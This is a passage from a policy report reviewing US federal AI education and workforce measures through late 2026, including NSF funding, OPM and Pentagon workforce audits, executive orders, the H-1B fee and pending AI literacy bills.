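Two-year colleges did better. In 2024 the NSF used its Advanced Technological Education program to fund a consortium, led by Miami Dade College, that helps community colleges build AI courses. The consortium's purpose is close to what Congress described, but the law calls for multiple national centers, and it is unclear whether the NSF counts the consortium as one.

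### Education at the AI institutes

The AI research institutes are the best-funded education-related part of the Act, although the NSF started the program in fiscal 2019, before the Act passed. According to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, the Act made the NSF the leader of a joint effort with other agencies. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, the institutes' total funding fell from $118.5 million to $69 million and the NSF's share rose from 54 to 76 percent, mostly because the Department of Agriculture cut its contribution from $40 million to $8 million.

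The Department of Education doubled its contribution over the same period, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, through its research arm. The sum is small, but the department's participation is a useful sign because Congress had not guaranteed it a place on the committee that coordinates AI education.

In 2025 the NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and their coordination hub. Their subjects include STEM education, and the agency expects them to prepare an "AI-ready workforce". The law requires every institute to support university teaching, but the published totals don't separate spending on teaching from spending on research.

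### Canceled grants and smaller budgets

In spring 2025 the NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many of them in STEM education, saying they no longer fit its priorities. According to AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers, the NSF awarded 8,377 new grants in fiscal 2025, a decrease of 21 percent. Section 5401 did not protect AI education grants from these cuts because it sets no minimum for them.

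For fiscal 2026 President Trump asked Congress for $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half of its previous budget. AI was one of three "critical activities" that the request favored, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion. The Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that all five agencies it reviewed received more than the president had requested.

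Congress kept the NSF's main research account at $7,176.5 million but reduced the STEM education account from $1,172 million to $938.25 million, a cut of 20 percent. Congress chose this cut in a year when it was otherwise defending the agency, and the cut probably matters more for AI teaching than the president's request does.

The administration proposed cuts again for fiscal 2027. Its proposal would cut AI funding by 32 percent from the fiscal 2025 level and STEM education, which it favors less, by 64 percent. AI education falls under both categories. Funding for the Noyce teacher scholarships would drop from $58.4 million to $18.22 million. The NSF estimates that the number of schoolteachers in its programs would fall from 37,000 to 8,600. If Congress responds as it did for fiscal 2026, the actual cuts will be much smaller.

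### The National Academies study and the advisory committee

Congress required the NSF to commission a National Academies study of AI and the workforce, due by 1 January 2023. The National Academies released *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in November 2024, almost two years late. The delay let the study cover developments after ChatGPT's release, which came only weeks before the original deadline.

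The study committee, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, treated AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that could raise productivity across the economy. It was much less sure how AI would affect jobs. AI could replace some kinds of expertise and make others more valuable, and the committee thought the balance would depend partly on choices by employers and governments. It expected the skills in demand to keep changing, so workers would need education throughout their careers, and it saw AI tutoring as one way to provide that. It also wanted much better data on how companies use AI and what happens to their workers. The committee was honest about the uncertainty, but its advice doesn't give Congress much help in deciding how much to spend on retraining, and for whom.

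The advisory committee also started late. Its first report was due on 1 January 2022, but the Secretary of Commerce did not name the 27 members until April 2022, and the report appeared in May 2023. Workforce was one of the report's main themes. The committee recommended better federal data on the labor market, more AI training for civil servants and immigration rules that would attract foreign specialists, all ideas the Commission had already raised. Later in 2023 it called for a national effort on AI literacy.

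The law requires a new report at least every three years, so the next one was due by May 2026. There is no evidence that the committee delivered it, and it is unclear whether the committee still meets.

### A job title instead of a job category

Under the AI in Government Act, OPM had until late June 2022 to define AI skills, set up or update a job series, count the government's AI workers and forecast how many it would need. It published the skills list in July 2023. At a House hearing on the AI workforce, Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that OPM had done none of the other tasks, MeriTalk reported.

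GAO reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its December audit of how civilian agencies were carrying out AI laws and orders. It recommended that OPM finish the job series, the count and the forecast, and OPM only partly agreed. OPM objected that no single series would fit, and it told Government Executive (2024) that its own study had confirmed that people do AI work in many different federal occupations.

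That argument is reasonable, since a statistician at the Census Bureau and a software engineer at the Navy may both build AI systems but have little else in common. But it doesn't excuse the delay. In Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho praised OPM's other recent work on AI hiring but called the delays "puzzling". He warned that without a forecast and a job series, the White House's planned "talent surge" could become a "talent blip".

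OPM responded on 29 April 2024 with *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, a memorandum from associate director Veronica Hinton (2024). It let agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to existing job titles. A machine learning engineer in the computer science series would stay in that series but carry the label, so a personnel office could identify her among the other computer scientists. The label would not help a talented programmer without a degree, who still could not qualify for that series.

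The guidance also sets different thresholds for AI work and for the AI title. A position counts as AI work if the employee spends at least 25 percent of their time on such work, among other conditions, but the title is for people who do AI work most of the time. An analyst who spends a third of the week on a prediction model would meet the time threshold for AI work but not get the title, so counting AI workers by title will miss some of them.

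Hinton also wrote that OPM had finished the count and the forecast, though the memorandum did not include the numbers. In May 2024 GAO accepted that those two tasks were complete but still considered the job series unfinished, so it apparently did not think the added title was enough. In its *Appendix* on audit recommendations for fiscal 2026, OPM lists its work on all three tasks as complete and says it is reporting this to GAO.

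Agencies moved faster when the White House was pressing them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate 2024 audit, checked 13 requirements on AI management and talent from President Biden's October 2023 executive order and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them by June 2024, within eight months. GAO chose which requirements to check, and some were probably easier than creating a job series, but the contrast with legally required work that was then two years overdue is still striking.

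OPM now has fewer staff to keep this work up to date. The forecast of AI jobs made in early 2024, for example, would need regular revision. GAO (2026) reported in July that OPM's staff fell by 35 percent between December 2024 and March 2026 and that OPM closed ten offices. More than half of those who left had at least 11 years of service. GAO warned that the losses could worsen OPM's existing skills gaps.

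### The Pentagon's uncounted AI workforce

The Defense Department has made less progress than OPM. The House Armed Services Committee asked in 2021 for a review of the department's AI workforce, and GAO published it two days after the civilian audit, also under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The department had described the kinds of AI work its people do and identified some occupations that do it, such as computer scientists. But it had not decided who would record those roles in its personnel databases or set a schedule for recording them. It therefore could not identify which of its people or posts belonged to the AI workforce, five years after making AI expertise a strategic priority.

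GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for the count, set a timeline, and make its personnel plans consistent with its strategy. The last recommendation also affects the count, because the department used several overlapping terms, including "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", both of which cover AI staff. In August 2024 the department promised to code the AI roles by September 2026 and complete other steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, and all three recommendations remained open. The September 2026 target has now passed with no public evidence that the coding is complete. Even on schedule, the work would end more than a year after the date by which the Commission wanted the department to be AI-ready.

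The FY2021 NDAA's training provisions are hard to assess because the Defense Department can't identify its AI staff, so it can't show what share of them it has trained or whether the people it trained have stayed. It is also unclear whether the department ever introduced the coding tests and incentive pay that section 241 required by 1 January 2023, or the separate aptitude test for computational thinking in section 594. The services may have run courses and pilots without reporting them in one place.

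### After the authorization ran out

Congress does not appear to have authorized new amounts for section 5401 since the old ones expired on 30 September 2025. The NSF's duties under the section continue, and its funding doesn't depend on those amounts. Congress funded the agency for fiscal 2026 even though they had expired. A House rule lets members object to appropriations that have no current authorization, but the House usually waives it. The NSF also lists its founding act of 1950 and the CHIPS and Science Act, both broader laws, among its current authorizations.

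Supporters of AI funding can no longer compare the NSF's budget with a target set by Congress. If the 5 percent increases had continued, the target for fiscal 2026 would have been about $1,108 million, and the president's request of $655 million would have covered 59 percent of it. But the target had done little for teaching, because Congress reserved none of it for education. A renewal with the same wording would leave that problem in place. Even a modest minimum for schools and two-year colleges, with a requirement to report results, would give Congress more control over AI education than another five years of larger totals.

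## AI education bills and executive orders from 2023 to 2026

The 2020 laws and the Commission's plan concentrated on specialists, soldiers and officials. While agencies were carrying out those laws, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of pupils and office workers began to use AI without any training in it. From 2023, presidents and members of Congress also pursued AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems without being a specialist. Presidents issued executive orders, which are quick but provide no funding. Members of Congress introduced bills, but none of those described here had become law by early December 2026.

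### The Biden order and its hiring drive

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on the safe development and use of AI. Its provisions on skills mostly concern the government's own staff. They address some of the same topics as chapter 6 of the Commission's report but create no new institution.

The order called for a "national surge in AI talent" in federal agencies. A White House task force tracked the hiring, and OPM expanded direct hiring for AI jobs. The order also encouraged pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from a single competition, so a data scientist whom one agency can't place may get an offer from another without applying again. Agency heads had to offer AI training to their employees, including managers, lawyers and purchasing staff.

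By the order's first anniversary, the White House had counted more than 250 hires. That is about half of one entering class at the academy the Commission wanted, but the hiring took one year, while the academy could have taken up to seven. The result supports the critics who told GAO that faster hiring would help more than a new campus.

The order also required the Department of Energy, with the NSF, to start a pilot program meant to train 500 new researchers by 2025. It gave the Department of Education a year to prepare an AI toolkit for school leaders, which the department published in October 2024. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to update its policy on visas for AI experts, including the O-1, as the Commission had advised.

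A new president can end a program that rests on an executive order, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No one lost their job because of the revocation itself, but that February agencies fired thousands of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires.

### The House task force

In December 2024 the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu led the 24-member group. The task force concluded that adopting AI requires AI literacy, and that schoolteachers need training and materials to promote it. It also wanted Congress to support the NSF's work on curricula and to improve the data on the AI workforce.

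The recommendations overlap with the Commission's, but the task force proposed no counterpart to NDEA II. Its ideas fit bills that committees could pass one at a time. In April 2026, Lieu combined many such bills into the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House, 2026). One title covers AI literacy in schools, scholarships, centers at two-year colleges and a national corps of STEM teachers. It also has a section that would write into law the literacy work of Trump's AI education task force, which suggests that Lieu, a leading House Democrat, thought some of that work worth keeping.

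### The April 2025 order on AI education

Trump had set up that task force on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. The order's policy is to promote "AI literacy and proficiency among Americans" through lessons for students, training for teachers and early exposure to the technology. It uses the definition of AI in section 5002 of the Initiative Act, as Biden's order did.

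The director of OSTP chairs the task force, and the Secretaries of Education and Labor are members. In 2020 Congress had let both departments stay off the committee that coordinates AI education, so this was an improvement. The order gave the members several jobs:

- Hold the Presidential AI Challenge.
- Find companies and nonprofit groups to supply online AI lessons for K-12 schools.
- Tell schools how they may spend existing federal grants on AI, and favor AI in grants for teacher training.
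- Expand apprenticeships in occupations related to AI.

The administration carried out the early steps roughly on time. In June 2025 more than 60 companies and organizations signed a White House pledge to provide AI resources for young people and teachers over four years. In July the Department of Education told states and districts that existing grants could pay for AI teaching materials, tutoring and career advice if these uses met the usual rules. In August the Department of Labor encouraged states to spend job-training money on AI literacy, and the White House opened the Challenge.

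The number of pledges does not show how many pupils used the materials or what they learned. The companies also have a commercial interest in the lessons, because a pupil who learns on one company's chatbot may become its customer.

Like the 2019 order, this order works through existing programs and depends on the money Congress appropriates. The administration requested deep cuts at the NSF in the same period. Agencies can favor AI in grant competitions, but with less money to award, they can fund training for fewer teachers.

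### The AI Action Plan and the Tech Force

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It directs the Departments of Education, Labor and Commerce and the NSF to make AI skills a central aim of their existing education and training funding. It asks the Treasury to clarify that employers can offer AI training as a tax-free benefit, and proposes an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Department of Labor to study how AI affects jobs. Lieu's package would put the hub into law.

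The plan also has a broader idea of an AI worker than the Commission, which concentrated on people who write, buy or use software. The plan includes the electricians and the heating and cooling technicians who build and run data centers. This addition seems sensible, since a country short of electricians can't use all the chips it makes, but covering so many occupations makes it harder to tell whether AI education itself is growing.

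The administration returned to temporary recruitment for its own staff in December 2025, when OPM announced the U.S. Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Expected pay was about $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and applicants did not need a degree. More than two dozen technology companies signed up as partners, and some would lend experienced managers.

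The Tech Force addresses the complaints about pay that officials had made to GAO, but it does not offer the lasting technical careers that the Commission wanted. Agencies that rely on people serving two-year terms must recruit a replacement for each one who leaves. The plan also came in the same year that the government closed or shrank several of its technology teams, so part of the recruitment makes up for experience it had just lost.

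### The H-1B fee

The Commission had expected immigration to supply many of the specialists that American schools could not. On 19 September 2025, however, Trump issued a proclamation that requires employers to pay $100,000 for a new petition for a worker outside the country under the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The usual fees had been a few thousand dollars. The requirement was to last twelve months, with the option of an extension.

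Trump argued that some companies use the visa to replace Americans with lower-paid staff. The proclamation cites the unemployment rate among recent computer science graduates as evidence. Like the Commission's count of vacancies, that figure covers computing in general and doesn't show whether the country has enough people who can do advanced AI research.

The H-1B fee normally does not apply to the group the Commission cared about most, foreign students who finish a doctorate at an American university and take a job in the United States. The immigration agency explained in October 2025 that employers need not pay it for people who change status inside the country. However, a separate rule of December 2025 makes the annual H-1B lottery favor higher-paid jobs, and new graduates are usually among the lower paid. The Commission wanted to give those graduates green cards without a lottery, which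 neither measure does.

For people still abroad, the flat fee comes to about $33,000 a year over the three years of a first visa. A company that pays a leading researcher several hundred thousand dollars can afford that, but a university hiring an assistant professor or a rural district hiring a mathematics teacher often can't. The fee could therefore work against the Initiative Act's aim of helping smaller universities recruit AI faculty, while doing much less to keep the largest companies from hiring whom they want.

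### The bills since 2023

In December 2023, Lisa Blunt Rochester, then a Democratic representative from Delaware, introduced one of the first AI literacy bills. According to Education Week, it defined AI literacy as understanding AI's basic principles, applications, limitations and ethical questions. It would have made clear that schools, colleges, libraries and nonprofits could use an existing $1.25 billion digital equity program for AI literacy. Trump announced the end of that program in May 2025, which shows the risk of relying on an existing program to fund a new subject.

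Other members of Congress sought to work through the Department of Education. Senator Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat, proposed a bill for the department to run a program that would widen access to technology education in schools and retrain workers. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a bill to encourage states to include AI in their academic standards (Congress.wiki, *RAISE Act of 2025*, 2025). The Commission had asked states to require computer science and statistics, but Husted's bill sets no course content and offers no funding.

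The main bills pending in late 2026 fall under two committees in each chamber, one for science and one for education.

| Bill | Who could receive money | Money authorized | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF AI Education Act, House version (H.R. 5351) | Students through their colleges, school staff, universities, nonprofits | $1,055.06 million a year for all of section 5401, fiscal 2027–2031 | House Science Committee approved it 33–0 in June |
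| NSF AI Education Act, Senate version | The same groups, plus two-year colleges and state and local education agencies | None | Introduced, not law |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584 and S. 4414) | Universities and nonprofits | None | House Science Committee approved it 34–1 in June; Senate bill in committee |
| K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act (H.R. 8747 and S. 5225) | States and school districts, from existing grants | None | House Education and Workforce Committee approved it 18–15; Senate bill in committee |
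| H.R. 10315 | Elementary and secondary schools | No amount announced | In the House Education and Workforce Committee since 8 September |

### The NSF AI Education Act

Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Jerry Moran (R-KS) introduced the first version in May 2024. Education Week reported that it offered scholarships to future teachers and to students of farming and advanced manufacturing, along with grants for research on teaching AI in schools. The sponsors let the NSF decide the size of the grant program. Representatives Vince Fong (R-CA) and Andrea Salinas (D-OR) sponsored a House version, which the House Science Committee approved that September. Both bills then stalled, and the House sponsors tried again a year later, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek bigger NSF role in AI education*.

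Their second attempt, the U.S. House's *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (2025), would amend section 5401(e) of the Initiative Act to add the support for students that Congress removed in 2020. The NSF could pay tuition, fees and a stipend for up to five years for undergraduate and graduate students in AI, and could fund fellowships of up to a year for teachers and other school staff. The director "may" provide this support, through new or existing programs, which is a weaker instruction than the "shall" in the 2020 provision for faculty grants, which the NSF has apparently never awarded.

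The House Science Committee replaced the bill's text before approving it in June 2026. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026) removes a plan for up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. It also drops the suggested preference for students of AI teaching, manufacturing and agriculture, an instruction to seek applications from rural and tribal colleges, and fellowships for industry specialists to teach. Salinas tried to restore the centers, but House Science Committee Republicans list her amendment as defeated by recorded vote.

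The substitute would extend the expired table in section 5401, authorizing $1,055,060,000 for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2031, about $5.28 billion in all, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The annual amount is the same as in fiscal 2025, so inflation would reduce its value each year. The president's fiscal 2027 request for AI at the NSF would cover 62 percent of that year's amount. As in 2020, the money would also cover research grants and computing, and the committee reserved none of it for education.

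Two details could cause problems. Only citizens, nationals and permanent residents could receive a scholarship or fellowship "under this paragraph", which also contains the technology ethics fellowships of 2020, so a British philosopher on a work visa at an American university would apparently become ineligible for those fellowships. The report on whether the scholarships work would be due seven years after enactment, about two years after the funding authorization ends.

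Moran and Cantwell's new version, the U.S. Senate's *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (2026), is a free-standing bill and much more ambitious. It requires at least five centers for two-year colleges and vocational schools, scholarships in four subject areas, and research on teaching AI to pupils from low-income, rural and tribal communities. It lets state education agencies and school districts apply for awards that give students access to AI tools. It also calls for prize competitions on ways to train at least a million workers by 2030.

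The bill uses "shall" throughout, but section 15 makes most of the duties binding only if enough money is available, and the bill authorizes none. One exception is guidance on using AI in elementary and secondary schools, which the NSF would have to publish within two years. The part on AI job categories requires the standards agency to publish a framework of AI work roles "not less than 540 days" after enactment. This wording sets an earliest date, but the senators surely meant a deadline.

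A related House bill, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, would have the same agency develop such a framework and have the NSF support fellowships for people who evaluate AI systems. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0 in the same session.

### The LIFT AI Act and the Tonko bill

Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the U.S. House's *LIFT AI Act* (2025) on 26 September 2025. LIFT stands for Literacy in Future Technologies. The bill is the closest successor to H.R. 8390, Tonko's 2020 bill, because it would also have the NSF pay for developing AI lessons for schools. The table's details of the Tonko bill come from summaries by Legilist and LegiScan.

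| Clause | H.R. 8390 (2020) | LIFT AI Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to award grants | NSF must start by 1 January 2022 | NSF "may" make awards, with no date |
| Type of program | New | New or existing |
| Recipients named | Colleges, universities, and state and federal research agencies | Colleges, universities, nonprofits, and groups of them |
| Schools covered | Public elementary and secondary schools | Elementary and secondary schools, including nonprofit private ones |
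| Content of lessons | Principles of AI, how it works, ethics and social implications | AI literacy, meaning effective use, critical reading of outputs, problem solving and reducing risk |
| Progression | Exercises suited to each grade | A nonbinding opinion that awards should recognize progress to harder topics |
| Teachers | Instructions with the exercises where needed | Courses, mentoring and other professional development |
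| Measuring results | Assessment among the bill's subjects | Tools to assess AI literacy |
| Choice of winners | Special review board | Competition with merit review |
| Noyce scholarships | Adds teachers whose curriculum relies on data analysis | No change |
| Money | No amount in the summary | None authorized |

The row on content shows the clearest change in purpose. Tonko wanted pupils to learn how AI works, while Kean and Amo mainly want them to use it well and notice when it is wrong. A Tonko exercise might have had a class train a small image classifier, whereas a LIFT lesson might ask pupils to find the invented source in a chatbot's essay. The newer aim suits a time when most pupils have access to a chatbot. But people judge outputs better when they know roughly how a system produces them, and the LIFT bill's definition of AI literacy does not require that knowledge, as Blunt Rochester's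 2023 definition did.

The LIFT AI Act is stronger than the Tonko bill on teachers and evaluation but weaker on almost everything that would require action. It would allow the NSF to do part of what section 5401(e)(1) already requires. It would not amend section 5401, so the money H.R. 5351 authorizes for that section would not cover it.

The bill's sponsors aligned it with the White House. One passage in its opening statement of opinion repeats the policy sentence of Trump's April 2025 executive order word for word, which may explain some of the Republican support. The bill has also drawn support from groups that often disagree. *“May the Force Be With You!” Amo Secures Committee Passage* (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, alongside Google and OpenAI.

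The House Science Committee approved the LIFT AI Act by 34 to 1, but it had also approved an earlier version in September 2024, which went no further. The sponsor of the only amendment offered in 2026 withdrew it, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the introduced text apparently stands. Congress Docket's *LIFT AI Act* (2026) shows no movement on a Senate companion since its introduction on 28 April 2026. On 6 December, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) still listed committee approval as the House bill's latest step.

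### Bills for the Department of Education

Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, took a different approach in H.R. 8747. Most districts never enter the NSF's competitions, but nearly all receive Department of Education money by formula. One formula program, under Title IV of the main federal law on schools, supports subjects such as music, civics and computer science, along with school safety and technology. It received about $1.38 billion in fiscal 2024.

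The House Education and Workforce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8747* (2026) would let states and districts use the program's funds for instruction in using AI safely, effectively and responsibly, and for training teachers, librarians and administrators. They would receive no extra money, so a district that hired an AI instructor would have to spend less on something else.

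The practical effect may be small because the program already covers computer science and has a general category for other activities, and the department had told schools in its July 2025 guidance that they could spend federal grants on AI. A clear line in the statute would still help district officials who fear an audit, and it would remain if a later administration withdrew the guidance.

The vote followed party lines. Two amendments failed, according to Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee. Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat, wanted to maintain the department's Office of Educational Technology, which had written Biden's toolkit for school leaders, and restore the staff that the Trump administration had eliminated in 2025. Jahana Hayes, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to deny the money to AI products whose makers have no public policy of alerting police or mental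 health professionals when a user discloses a plan to harm others or signs of suicide. On 4 August 2026, four Republican senators and no Democrats introduced the *K–12 AI Literacy and Readiness Act of 2026* in the Senate.

H.R. 10315, of 8 September 2026, is very likely the AI LABS Act that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had announced four days earlier with Obernolte. According to his office's announcement, *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026), schools would set up AI labs like the computer labs of a generation ago, and teachers would get training. The department could create a new grant program or use existing ones. It would then study who received the resources and how they used them, which none of the other school bills require so directly. The announcement gives no funding amount, though equipment ages quickly and districts have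 to pay to replace it.

### Doubts about AI in classrooms

Gottheimer promoted his labs while warning about AI. His office cited a poll in which nearly two-thirds of New Jersey students admitted using AI to cheat. MeriTalk reported that he told an audience at a middle school that he did not want children who can prompt a chatbot but "can't write a paragraph on their own".

Evidence on how AI affects learning is thin, and some of it supports his worry. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and others with a version that gave hints designed by teachers. Compared with students who practiced without AI, the first group solved 48 percent more practice problems and the second 127 percent more. On an exam without AI, the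 students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had received the hints scored about the same.

The study covered one school system and one subject and used a 2023 model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The result suggests that a tool's design matters a great deal. It is also more relevant to teaching with AI than to teaching about it. A lesson on how chatbots make mistakes may do no harm, and might have helped the students who relied on theirs too much. Several of the bills fund both kinds of teaching under one heading. H.R. 5351, for instance, requires recipients of its school research awards to emphasize preparing new teachers to integrate AI into their classrooms, and also supports materials for teaching AI as a subject.

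In August 2026, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Salinas to study the effects of AI in education. Salinas had also sponsored the NSF AI Education Act, so she was trying both to expand AI education and to check its effects. The announcement from Whitesides's office, *Reps. Whitesides, McClain-Delaney, and Salinas Introduce Bill to Help Study Impact*, lists attention span, independence in learning, social development and excessive trust in AI among the topics.

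The NSF would have 18 months to hold workshops with teachers, school leaders and parents, and another six months to publish a report on the gaps in research, according to PolicyRisk. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the report would have been due around the end of 2028, and studies to fill those gaps would have come later. In a voice vote in June, the House Science Committee had accepted a shorter version, which adds workshops on AI's effects on children to H.R. 5351.

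Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) described states and districts as trying to catch up with AI tools that students and teachers already use. Turner (2026), in *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school*, reported that about 100 teenagers played senators at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston and voted on an AI policy for schools, because Congress had not passed one. New York City, the country's largest school district, turned to a moratorium. None of the federal bills would override that choice, because they offer money and materials and let states and districts decide how to use them.

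### The FY2027 defense bill

The NDAA was the last large bill of the 2025–2026 Congress that could still include an AI education measure. Congress still uses it for small training requirements. The FY2026 law requires the Secretary of Defense to write a policy on the secure use of AI that includes training staff to find and reduce vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes FY26 Defense Policy Bill*.

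On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text for fiscal 2027. The House released its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The nine divisions of the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still include unrelated measures, such as a water resources act and a forest management act, but none corresponds to the division that carried the Initiative Act in 2020.

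The title on research, where Congress put most of the AI training provisions of the FY2021 law, has sections on data security for AI systems and on attracting scientists to the Pentagon's advanced research agency. None of its headings concerns AI literacy or AI courses. A smaller provision on either subject could still be in the titles on personnel and cyberspace or in the last division, "Other Matters". The bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, as Fong and Salinas did in 2025.
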